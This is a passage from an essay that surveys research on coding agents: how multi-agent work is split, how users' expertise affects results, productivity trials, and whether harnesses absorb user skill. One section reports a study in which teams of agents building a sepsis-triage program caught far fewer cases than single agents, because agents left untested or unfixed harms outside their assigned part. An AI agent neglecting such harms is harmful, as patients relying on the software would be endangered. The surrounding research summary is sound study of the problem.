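How the work is split can matter more than the number of agents. Suppose the shop needs four new files, each of which takes an agent 20 minutes. The product page depends on the reviews code and the receipt email depends on the payments code, so an agent can't start the page or the email until the code it depends on is finished.

| Split | Time | Dependencies between agents |
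|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80 minutes | 0 |
| Two agents, one for reviews and payments code, one for the page and the email | 60 minutes | 2 |
| Four agents, one per file | 40 minutes | 2 |
| Two agents, one for reviews and the page, one for payments and the email | 40 minutes | 0 |

Four agents can be no faster than two, while having two more places to misunderstand each other. Yang, Nie and colleagues (2026) express this tradeoff as a formula in *When Parallelism Pays Off*. It scores a split of the work as W + αC, with lower scores being better. W is the time taken by the longest chain of work, C is the total strength of the dependencies between different agents' work, and α is the weight given to those dependencies. Their program maps the dependencies, sets aside the few files that nearly everything uses, and groups the rest so that closely linked files go to the same agent.

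They compared it with three alternatives on 18 Python projects:

| Arrangement | Tests passed | Time per project | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 20.1% | 46 minutes | $1.03 |
| One agent per file | 23.3% | 30 minutes | $1.65 |
| Claude Code's own agent teams | 16.3% | 11 minutes | $0.38 |
| Files grouped by dependency | 34.1% | 22 minutes | $0.67 |

Grouping beat the single agent on all three measures and helped most in projects with many dependencies per file. But every arrangement used GPT-5 mini, a small model that failed most of the tests however the work was split.

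The strongest current models have less to gain. *AECP* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both the waiting and the misunderstandings. Before coding a module, an agent writes a contract stating what the module will offer to the others. The harness turns the contract into a placeholder so other agents can start immediately. It then rejects finished code that visibly departs from it, and makes the affected agents read any revision to the contract.

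With Claude Opus 4.8 on 104 library-building tasks, a single agent passed 65% of the hidden tests, a team that exchanged ordinary messages passed 51%, and a team with contracts passed 68%. On another set of 50 tasks, the single agent scored 71% and the contract team 70%. Across five models and three benchmarks, contracts raised the average from 47% to 52%, but the teams using them consumed 46% more tokens than a single agent.

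Xue and colleagues also let the lead agent decide how many workers each of the 104 tasks needed. It chose one worker for 39 tasks and more than three for only 3. The average score was the same as with a fixed team of three, and the tasks took 19% less time. Deciding when not to split a task is a large part of good orchestration, and here the lead agent did this using a map of the dependencies, with no help from the user.

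*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (Ren, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of organising a team of agents on ten web projects, but included no single-agent baseline. On a messaging app, DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 89.9 out of 100 when the work passed through fixed stages from design to testing, and 43.0 when agents proposed changes for one another to approve. On the same app, GPT-5.5's best scores stayed between 86 and 96 under all ten arrangements, but Claude Opus 4.8's ranged from 72 to 97, so the arrangement can matter even with a strong model. On a system for tracking a company's equipment, giving one agent a whole feature scored 82.4, while dividing the work by technical layer scored 57.2.

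### Who answers for the whole

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, found a failure that more conversation didn't fix. Their agents built an eight-step invoice calculation. Teams of two and four succeeded in nine runs out of ten. Teams of eight, with one agent per step, failed all ten times, always over rounding. The agent that computed the tax had instructions not to round it, and the agent that formatted the invoice had instructions to round once at the end. They discussed rounding in every run but never settled it, because neither was responsible for the boundary between the two steps. In the smaller teams, one agent was responsible for both steps and reconciled them.

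A similar gap can make a team less safe than its members. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, had agents write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, and no program could do both. The researchers compared how a single agent balanced the two requirements with how a team of one project manager and eight coders did, using the same model throughout.

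Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases as a team than alone. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and about 1 point for the older Sonnet 4.6. But the gap doesn't always grow with capability. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, and less likely to fix a harm they noticed outside their assigned part. Accounting for whether any agent tested, noticed and tried to fix the problem removed 84% of the gap on the sepsis task. The explanation fits the recommender less well.

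Group chats and mutual review, which many users would try first, didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to tell the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. The experiments used only Claude models, and "safer" here means closer to the choice a single agent makes.

Destefanis and Aste, by contrast, got no reliable improvement from telling one agent that it was the coordinator. That agent received only a title, whereas the safety lead was responsible for a specific result and could change other agents' code. The tasks also differed, but making one person answerable for the whole is old management advice, which favours the view that good orchestration draws on ordinary skill at leading people. The two instructions are now written down, so any user can copy them.

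### Whether the person or the tools changed

Gergely Orosz, who writes about the software industry, thinks running several agents comes naturally to senior engineers from large companies because, as he writes in a post Willison reprints, they are used to overseeing parallel work and getting things done between interruptions. Willison is an experienced engineer, but in February 2026 he still lost track of a feature that one of his agents had written the day before. He eventually recovered it from the session logs.

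The most detailed account of a personal limit comes from Rémy Duthu, an engineer at Mergify, which sells tools for merging code. In March 2026 he advised people to run no more than two agents, because a third overloaded him. Eleven weeks later, he reported in *How Agents Work With Parallel Agents* (Duthu, 2026) that he was running as many as a dozen and felt less frazzled than he had with two.

He credits two changes in the tools. Agents could now finish a whole task from a clear goal, and Claude Code had added a screen that shows which session is waiting for him. He had also changed his habits, giving each session a recognisable name and keeping the session until the code is in use, in case a reviewer asks a question late.

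Duthu's capacity for interruptions hardly changed. He says that having two agents need him in the same five minutes is exactly as taxing as it always was, and that more than two almost never need him that close together. By the formula above, a person fully occupied by two agents spends as long on each task as the agent does, while a person who keeps twelve busy spends one minute for every eleven the agent spends. His dozen agents aren't all busy, since many sessions are finished and waiting for approval, so the real change is smaller than the count suggests.

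His colleagues had to supply some of the attention he saved, because a person still reviews every change. He closed about thirty small issues this way in three weeks. He admits that review got worse and that some of the chores may not have been worth a reviewer's time. He thinks the team is faster overall but isn't sure that its new, lighter reviews will hold up.

Duthu's tools and habits changed over the same eleven weeks, so his history can't show which of them let him run a dozen agents. Comparing him with a colleague who first picked up agents in June could. If she reached a dozen within a week or two, using the same screen and copying his naming habit, the tools were mostly responsible. If she stalled at two or three while he kept running twelve, he had learned something she couldn't get from the tools or his article.

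## Who gets better results, and why

Even a careful comparison of Duthu with one colleague would cover only two people at one company. Premise 2 is that people differ in how well they use agents, for reasons that ordinary engineering skill doesn't fully explain, and testing it takes data on many more people. Anthropic has that data because it makes Claude Code and can analyse how its customers use it.

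### Anthropic's 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The model Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions, and the researchers saw only group totals. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it, such as which files to change.

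The model rated how expert each person seemed at the task, on a five-step scale from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the person framed the request, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they tended to correct the agent or the other way round. The rating is specific to the task, so a senior engineer asking their first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner.

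Anthropic also gives the example of an accountant who has never used Python and wants a script to reconcile accounts, which means checking that two sets of records agree. The accountant counts as an expert at this task because they tell the agent exactly which rules to enforce and notice that the script mishandles an unusual month-end case.

The same model then judged whether each person got what they wanted. Anthropic excluded the 7.7% of sessions with no clear goal. Its strictest measure, verified success, also requires firm evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, a saved change that matches the request, or the user's confirmation that the result worked. A session "hit trouble" if the transcript had clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

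| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Gave up after trouble with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

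For most of these figures, Anthropic compared only sessions from the same month in which the same broad kind of user did the same kind of work, on the same subject and at a similar estimated freelance marketplace price. Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, and experts do only slightly better than intermediates.

Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical expert's prompt set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with 5 actions and 600 words for a novice. After Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over four steps, that is about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, so most of the raw gap reflects differences in those factors.

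### Programmers and other professions

The model could infer a person's occupation in about 70% of sessions, from clues such as file names, documents and vocabulary. Anthropic told it not to treat programming itself as a sign of a programming job. Among sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. The rates for at least partial success were 89% and 88%. Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, but the five-point gap stayed the same.

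Managers did slightly better than software workers. Anthropic suggests that management skills may carry over to directing an agent, as they did in Weidmann, Xu and Deming's puzzle experiment. It also suggests that managers may simply be more likely to tell the agent that the work is good, which the model counts as verification.

A small gap doesn't show that programming ability hardly matters. A lawyer who uses Claude Code is unusual, and may have been programming as a hobby for years. The occupation figures also appear to be plain shares of sessions, without the matching that Anthropic used for expertise. Success is judged against each person's own goal, so a lawyer whose script finds missing clauses in contracts counts the same as an engineer who replaces a payment system. Nobody examined the quality of the code, and Anthropic can't tell whether anyone used it afterwards.

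### What the expertise rating measures

The expertise rating and the outcome come from the same transcript, so they aren't independent. Suppose two people ask an agent for a script that totals an online shop's monthly sales, and both get one that works. The first person also asks the agent to write and run tests, which raises their expertise rating, and the passing tests make their success count as verified. The second person doesn't ask for tests, so they score lower on both measures even though their script works just as well.

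This can't explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on the looser measure, which doesn't require such evidence. They failed outright in 23% of sessions, compared with 8–9% for intermediates and above. But a long, confused session might be rated as a novice's work no matter who was typing, which would exaggerate the gap. Some errors would understate it, since correcting the agent raises a person's expertise rating and also counts as a sign of trouble.

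Anthropic checked the model's answers against automatic logs and a stronger model, but the stronger model read the same transcripts, so it could have made the same mistake. Rating expertise from the first prompt alone, before anything has gone right or wrong, would be a simple improvement. Measuring it outside the session, as the Zurich experiment did with a computer science test, would be better still.

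The second problem is that the rating may reflect skill with agents as well as domain knowledge. Anthropic concludes that the ability to steer the agent comes mostly from knowing the domain. But precise requests, sensible checks and timely corrections are also what Willison and Karpathy mean by directing agents well. A veteran accountant who types "fix the report" would get a low rating, while someone who knows little accounting but is good with agents might get a higher one by asking for a list of the usual reconciliation rules and a test of each.

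Anthropic's study can't separate domain expertise from skill with the tool, and it doesn't record how much practice anyone had. The sample has fewer than two sessions per person on average, too few to show whether the same people keep succeeding. Anthropic also left out sessions that other programs start automatically, which probably include some of the most elaborate set-ups.

### Years of experience

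In *Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026), Daniotti and colleagues found that experience mattered a great deal among programmers. They analysed more than 30 million commits, or saved changes, that 160,097 developers made to public Python projects from 2019 to 2024.

The researchers first had to work out which code came from AI. They collected functions people wrote in 2018, before capable code models existed. One language model described each function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The researchers then trained a classifier on the human and AI versions. Given one function of each kind, it would rate the AI version as more likely to be AI-written about 96% of the time.

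By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of new Python functions in the United States. Daniotti and colleagues compared each American developer's output across quarters, allowing for trends that affected everyone, and found that going from no AI use to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The gain came entirely from experienced developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers had no statistically significant gain, although newcomers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%.

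The researchers think senior developers understand AI-written code faster and spot its mistakes sooner. If so, engineering judgement explains the gain. The people who used AI most gained least, as in the Zurich experiment, so practice is slightly less likely to be the explanation.

Several things weaken the result. Commits measure how much work people do, not how well they do it. A developer may start using AI in a quarter when they have more time for open-source work, which would raise both AI use and commits. "Experience" here means years on GitHub, so an engineer with 20 years at a bank and a month-old account would count as a newcomer. The data end before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

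Experiments inside companies found the opposite pattern. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises three, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, with 4,867 developers in total. AI assistance raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, and less experienced developers gained the most. These experiments are better evidence of cause because the companies assigned access to the AI tools at random. But studies of this kind tested tools that complete code or answer questions, as *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) points out.

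Perhaps a junior employee gets a well-defined task and a senior colleague to review the result, while a beginner in an open-source project often gets neither. Agents might shift the advantage towards experienced people, because using agents involves less typing and more checking, but neither set of results can show whether this happens.

### METR's two trials

METR's trials could better measure the effect of AI because they randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks, and when they were allowed AI, they mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and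 afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI.

That result is out of date because the models have improved greatly since then. The trial is still useful here because it recorded how well the developers knew each task and how much they had used the tool.

Familiarity with the work seemed to make AI less useful. Developers lost more time on tasks they already knew how to do, and some reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, such as which odd line of code to keep for backward compatibility. By contrast, one developer who had never used a particular Git feature thought AI saved three hours.

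This can be compatible with Anthropic's finding because Anthropic measured results with an agent, while METR measured the change that AI made. Suppose an expert can fix a bug in one hour alone and 70 minutes with an agent, while a newcomer needs five hours alone and two with the agent. The newcomer gains far more from AI, but the expert still finishes sooner with it. Employers choosing whom to hire care mostly about results with an agent, but researchers need both measurements to find out whether there is a separate skill.

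Practice with Cursor made no clear difference in the 2025 trial. The 44% of developers who had used it before were slowed down about as much as the rest. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks didn't change the result either, so early unfamiliarity didn't explain the slowdown. The one apparent exception was the only developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who worked about 25% faster with AI. Becker and colleagues thought this might be a sign that long practice helps.

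A second developer then told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed him down. With his tasks included, the estimated speedup for developers with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience fell from about 25% to about zero. Two developers are too few to show that practice doesn't help, but the trial's best evidence that it does had come from one person.

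METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, but the design stopped working. Becker, Rush and colleagues explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed were holding back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder too.

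The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with a range of 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures poor estimates and thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial was missing the tasks and people with the most to gain. For the question of skill, the missing people are a bigger problem than the wrong average, because any developers who are exceptionally good with agents were probably among those who refused to give them up.

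The returning developers improved from 19% slower to perhaps 18% faster with AI. Practice may not be the reason, since their models and tools had also changed and only ten of the 16 came back.

An outside analyst reworked METR's published data to see how much the developers differed. The analyst estimated that AI saved about 6% of developers' time overall, with a saving of 12% on tasks where the developer had predicted it would save at least an hour and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. The analyst gave no margins of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it showed larger differences. There were only about 14 tasks per developer, so some of the variation between them is chance. Even the 25% saving is far smaller than the savings in METR's transcript note, where one of seven staff members seemed to work about 12 times as fast. The difference fits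 METR's concern that the heaviest users had left the trial, as well as its warning that the transcript figures are too high.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. People with more experience of AI tools reported larger gains, which is consistent with practice improving results. But the same pattern could appear because people who enjoy a tool use it more and think better of it. Developers in the 2025 trial also overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points. Seven survey respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two measures. METR could find public work by two of them, and is confident that both overstated their gains.

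### Four robot programmers

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* is one of the few studies that record people's experience in their field separately from their experience with AI. The study took place at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. Customers' code is confidential, so the engineers used Claude Code with GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model running on the company's own server. On two days, eight weeks apart, they did refactoring, documentation, debugging and three kinds of movement programming, half with the agent and half without.

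The engineers finished 4 of 21 tasks within the time limit with the agent, and 14 of 21 without it. The team lead, who knew which programs came from the agent, on average gave those programs lower marks for how well they worked. The agent matched the engineers' unaided work only on a highly repetitive job, writing the movement routines between a long list of positions. That job accounts for three of the four tasks finished with the agent.

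Fares and Herbold, who ran the study, prepared three skill files for common jobs but observed that the engineers ignored them, with one exception. The engineers asked the agent for every change, including adding or removing a comma, and it often rewrote large parts of the program in response. The conversations grew very long, and the agent drifted away from solutions that had been nearly right. The engineers were still working this way eight weeks later, although they had been free to use the agent in the meantime.

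The researchers conclude that experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. Their results for each engineer give that only partial support:

| Engineer | Years with the robot software | Use of AI before the study | Finished with the agent | Finished without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 14 | weekly | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| D2 | 7.5 | almost daily | 2 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| D3 | 7 | a few times a month | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
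| D4 | 10 | rarely or never | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

D2 used AI most and finished the most tasks with the agent, but also finished the most without it, so D2 may just be the fastest of the four. D3, who missed the second day, finished the same share with the agent as D2. D4 better supports the researchers' claim, having done well alone and finished nothing with the agent, though finishing a single task with the agent would have weakened that evidence.

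The study shows that experienced engineers can use an agent badly, and in ways that have little to do with their knowledge of the job. But knowing when to change a comma by hand is a simple skill that a colleague could explain in a minute. The setting was also hard for an agent because the model was far weaker than the best available, the programming language was niche, and the agent couldn't see the simulation that the engineers use to check how a robot moves.

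### How experienced developers supervise agents

If engineering experience explains good results, experienced developers ought to handle agents differently. Between August and October 2025, Huang, Reyna and colleagues watched 13 developers with at least three years of professional experience work with agents for 45 minutes each, and surveyed 99 more, for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025).

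The developers had the agents carry out only a few steps at a time, with a median of 1.8 per prompt. Two had plans of more than 70 steps, but neither let the agent do more than six at once. Nine of the 13 were working in areas they knew, and reviewed every change. The three who let the agent lead were working in unfamiliar areas. They didn't always read the code, but they watched the agent's decisions and tested what the program did. Survey respondents said they changed the agent's code about half the time.

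They were also selective about which tasks they gave to agents. Among survey respondents who mentioned simple tasks, 33 thought agents suitable and one did not. For complex tasks, 3 thought agents suitable and 16 did not, and for business logic or work that needs domain knowledge, 2 did and 15 did not. Newer models can probably handle some of the work that respondents considered unsuitable.

When asked what made the difference, 65 of the 99 respondents and 11 of the 13 observed developers named their own expertise. Huang and colleagues call this domain expertise, but it includes the ability to read and debug code and to turn product requirements into a plan. This is mostly engineering experience, which Anthropic's accountant doesn't have. Some respondents also said that practice with agents had improved their results, and one participant described learning to prompt as trial and error.

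These opinions come from people who mostly like agents, since the researchers found their survey respondents through AI projects on GitHub. Nobody measured whether developers who reviewed every change produced better software, or produced it faster, than those who didn't. Huang and colleagues consider it an open question whether their participants were using agents as effectively as they could.

In *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026) examined 9,427 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that agents had helped produce by August 2025. They classed the fifth of developers who had done the largest share of their project's earlier work as core, and the rest as peripheral. Core developers more consistently required the project's automatic checks to pass before accepting an agent's change, while peripheral developers were more likely to accept one without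 running any checks. Both groups usually accepted the agent's code without modification, doing so in about 74% of cases.

This finding fits the idea that experienced engineers bring their habits with them, and checks are among the best-supported ways to get more from an agent. But core developers know their particular project, so the finding may reflect knowledge of that code as well as engineering experience. Cynthia and colleagues didn't test whether the changes that skipped the checks caused more problems later.

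### Three explanations, and what would separate them

Domain expertise, engineering experience and practice with agents could each explain why some people get better results. To separate their effects, a study has to measure each one and judge results by something other than participants' own accounts.

| Study | Domain expertise | Engineering experience | Practice with agents | Measure of results |
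|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | a model's rating, which may include skill with agents | only whether the person works in software | none | a model's judgement of the same transcript |
| Daniotti and colleagues | none | years on GitHub | only how much AI code they used | number of commits |
| Becker and colleagues, 2025 trial | developers' own ratings of how well they knew each task | everyone was highly experienced | hours with Cursor | time taken |
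| *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* | years with the robot software | the same years | how often they used AI | tasks finished in time, and the team lead's ratings |

None of the studies can fully separate the three explanations. METR's 2025 trial comes closest, because random assignment isolates the effect of AI and its records distinguish familiarity from practice. In the trial, familiarity reduced the benefit of AI, and practice made no clear difference. But the trial had 16 participants and used tools that are now far out of date. It also included no inexperienced engineers, so it couldn't test the second explanation.

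Riedl and Weidmann's method of measuring people's ability both alone and with AI would be a better starting point if someone adapted it from multiple-choice questions to software. A researcher could recruit accountants and programmers who have never used a coding agent and test each person's knowledge of accounting and programming. A random half would then spend a month working with an agent. Afterwards, everyone would build several accounting tools with the same agent and budget, and hidden tests would check the results.

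If domain expertise matters most, the accountants should do best whether or not they had the month of practice. If engineering experience matters most, the programmers should do best. If practice matters, accountants and programmers who had the month should each beat their peers who didn't, and some of them should improve much more than their test scores predict. Nobody would have to go back to writing software by hand for weeks, a requirement that made METR's second trial so hard to run.

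## Whether better tools remove the need for the skill

A study like that would measure how much skill matters with one year's agents, and better agents would probably be on sale before anyone published the results. Premise 3 says that results will go on depending on what users arrange around the model even as the tools improve. The case against it is the absorption argument, which has three steps:

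1. Much of what good users do makes up for something that the model or the harness does badly.
2. Vendors notice what those users do and build it into the harness.
3. A later model is strong enough to do without it altogether.

If all three hold, a technique loses its value within months, and a beginner with this year's agent does as well as an expert did with last year's.

Vendors build in what works elsewhere. In *Harness Engineering* (2026), which shares its title with Lopopolo's article, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and compared eight of them with versions from three months earlier. In that time OpenAI's Codex had copied Claude Code's names for its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points in a session). It could also import a user's Claude Code sessions and settings. Some harnesses now keep their own notes between sessions or verify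 the work when the agent tries to stop, both of which users used to arrange themselves.

### Two skills that faded

Something similar happened to prompt engineering. In 2023 companies hired specialists in wording requests to language models, and Anthropic advertised one such job at up to $335,000 a year. By April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* was calling the job obsolete. Models had become better at inferring what people meant, and companies had taught ordinary employees to write prompts. Only the first change is absorption. The second bears on premise 4, because wording a request well still helped but no longer required a specialist.

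In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament let people enter with any combination of players and chess engines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process. For some years, handling engines well looked like a skill of its own, much as orchestration does now. Then the engines grew so strong that a person who overruled them usually made the play worse. In correspondence chess, where players may consult engines for days, almost every top-level game now ends in a draw.

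But the rules of chess define a win, so an engine can look for better moves without asking the player what they want. An agent working on the online shop's checkout has no such rule. Whether coding agents follow the same path as chess engines therefore depends on what their users contribute.

### Four kinds of contribution

| What the user supplies | Example from the online shop | What could make it unnecessary |
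|---|---|---|
| A workaround for a weakness in the model | asking for a plan, then starting a fresh session to carry it out | a stronger model or harness |
| A fact the agent could find | how the new version of the payments library works | better search and memory |
| A fact only people hold | the accountants run `old_tax/` every month | access to wherever somebody wrote it down |
| A decision someone must answer for | whether a customer who paid by voucher gets money back | nothing technical |

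The boundaries between these kinds of contribution aren't sharp. An agent can discover that the test suite takes 25 minutes, but only by waiting 25 minutes, so a user may still want to mention it. The sorting is still useful because the evidence that better tools absorb a contribution differs greatly between kinds.

### Workarounds for weak models

In July 2026, Anthropic removed most of the workarounds it had built into Claude Code. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company deleted more than 80% of the agent's system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations.

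The old prompt told the agent to write no comments by default, and never more than one short line. Anthropic's engineers knew this rule was wrong for some code, but they kept it because older models wrote so many incorrect comments without it. The new prompt tells the agent to write code that resembles the code around it and to "match its comment density, naming, and idiom". In transcripts of their own work, the engineers had also found single requests in which the system prompt, the skill files and the user gave conflicting instructions about comments. The model usually worked out what the user wanted, but it had to spend effort resolving the conflict first.

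Anthropic now gives users different advice as well:

| Earlier advice | Advice for Claude 5 models |
|---|---|
| Give the model rules | Let it judge from the surroundings |
| Show examples of how to use a tool | Design the tool so that its inputs make the use obvious |
| Put everything in the context at the start | Split it into files that the agent loads when it needs them |
| Repeat important instructions | Say it once, in the tool's description |
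| Save notes to the instruction file by hand | Let the harness save them |
| Write a simple specification | Supply richer material, such as a test suite, a working mock-up or a scoring guide |

Three of these six changes give the user less to do: dropping rules, dropping repetition and letting the harness keep the notes. Designing a tool well or splitting up a long file takes about as much thought as before. Producing a test suite or a mock-up takes more work than writing a simple specification, so at least one of the changes goes against the absorption argument.

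The 80% figure is weaker evidence about users than it sounds, because the deleted text was Anthropic's own and no user had to write it or know that it existed. The article also gives no scores, and small losses are as hard to detect here as they were in Khatri's experiment. Still, a company that sells an agent has good reason to keep instructions that help it, and similar general advice did little good in the experiments on instruction files. Claude Code now also has a command, `claude doctor`, that trims a user's own instruction and skill files, so users don't have to learn which of their old workarounds to delete.

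Orchestration may be going the same way, at least for some tasks. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) tested agents on past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build predictive models and a hidden score ranks the entries. Each agent had 24 hours and one graphics processor. The researchers started with a model that could only return text, then added one arrangement at a time, keeping the model, hardware and time limit the same.

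Letting the model read files, edit them and run commands made by far the largest difference, and very little else helped. The researchers tried four rules for choosing which earlier attempt the agent should build on, and the biggest gap between any two was 2.7 percentile points, which chance could explain. A simpler setup won more medals than any of the four rules: a single session that ran for the full 24 hours, with a short prompt to continue whenever the agent stopped.

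Adding more agents to that session didn't improve it. On 14 of the contests, the share of medals was:

| Arrangement | Medal rate |
|---|---|
| One long session | 55.7% |
| One long session with subagents | 45.2% |
| Three long sessions in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three parallel sessions that could message each other | 33.3% |

Only the last row is clearly worse than the first. Brilliantov and colleagues also ran four published harnesses that other teams had built for this kind of work. With GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, the plain session won medals in 62.5% of contests, and the best of the four harnesses won them in 47.1%. The only hint that an elaborate harness can help came from a much smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, which did slightly better with one of them. That difference could also be chance, but it fits the idea that elaborate harnesses help weak models most.

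Kaggle contests resemble chess, because a score settles who won. An agent can estimate its own score by setting aside some of the data to test its predictions, so no user has to judge an entry. The researchers also tested only generic machinery, not project facts or the kind of checks that a team writes for its own product. But there is similar evidence from ordinary software work. Brilliantov and colleagues cite Sghaier and colleagues, who looked at 35 releases of software-engineering harnesses and found no statistically significant improvement on SWE-bench when the model stayed the same.

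A good harness can still save a lot of money. The long session resent its whole history at every step, so its model use cost about $12 per run, compared with about $2 for one of the rival harnesses. Renting the graphics processor for a day cost more than either. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. However, one person who knows this can choose the harness for everybody else at a company.

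Users can still have something to learn after better tools make old workarounds unnecessary. In 2024 Eaman Jahani and colleagues had nearly 1,900 people try to recreate a picture by writing prompts for an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or its stronger successor, DALL-E 3. People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target. The researchers then ran each group's prompts through the other group's model, and estimated that about half of the gain came from the better model and half from people adapting, mostly by writing longer and more descriptive prompts. For a third group, a language model rewrote every prompt before it reached DALL-E 3, which removed more than half of the gain.

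Those image generators are long out of date, but the experiment shows how users can get more from a better model by changing what they do. It also suggests the change isn't very hard to make, because untrained people managed it in one short session. That supports premise 3 more than premise 4.

### Facts the agent could find

Claude Code now saves notes about a project without being asked, and it loads the full definitions of some tools only after searching for them. Both features reduce how much context users have to ration by hand. A more ambitious idea is to have agents write the skill files.

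When agents on SkillsBench wrote skill files from memory, the files made results worse. *OpenSkill* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) let the agent do research first. The agent searched public documentation, code and web pages, then wrote its skill files and built practice tests from facts it had found, such as the number of rows in a public dataset. It revised the files up to three times against those tests, without access to the real ones.

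| Agent and model | No skill files | Researched by the agent | Written by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 25.5% | 43.6% | 44.5% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 42.1% | 44.8% |

On average, then, public sources supplied nearly everything that the human files did. Results differed widely between fields, although each field has only a few tasks. In software, the researched files beat the human ones in both set-ups, with success rates of 59.9% and 38.8% for Opus 4.6. In health, GPT-5.2 succeeded 90.0% of the time with the human files and 27.9% with its own. In manufacturing, Opus 4.6 succeeded 46.7% of the time with the human files and never with its own. Agents may be able to research software well because programmers publish so much about programming.

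Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, went further and had an agent improve skill files by trial and error. The agent reads the records of failed attempts, works out what went wrong and proposes one or two revised files. A separate agent that hasn't seen this reasoning then accepts or rejects each revision. The first agent can try at most four revisions per skill file. Its own instructions are also a skill file, which it had earlier improved by the same procedure. Without that earlier improvement, the method scored 55.9%, about the same as the human files.

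Tao and colleagues tuned the files on a published dataset and tested them on 83 SkillsBench tasks, using GPT-6 Luna in Codex:

| Field (number of tasks) | No skill file | Written by people | Skill∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (83) | 45.5% | 56.4% | 60.7% |
| Software engineering (14) | 40.0% | 47.1% | 65.7% |
| Mathematics (5) | 36.0% | 40.0% | 92.0% |
| Natural science (14) | 50.0% | 67.1% | 57.1% |
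| Finance (9) | 28.9% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Cybersecurity (7) | 51.4% | 68.6% | 51.4% |

Software engineering stands out again, because two other automatic methods in the same test also beat the human files there, scoring 55.7% and 60.0%. In finance and cybersecurity, the optimised files were no better than having none. The comparison slightly favours the automatic methods, since the human writers did not get to watch GPT-6 Luna fail and then revise their files. But Skill∞ kept its lead of 4 to 5 points when the researchers switched to another model or harness.

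The method still needs a person to write an automatic test that shows the agent whether each attempt succeeded. For the shop's payments library this is fairly easy, because a test can confirm that a payment went through. A user who can define success can now leave much of the instruction-writing to an agent. The work shifts from writing documentation to writing checks, which weakens the case that writing good skill files for programming will stay a valuable ability.

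### Facts only people hold

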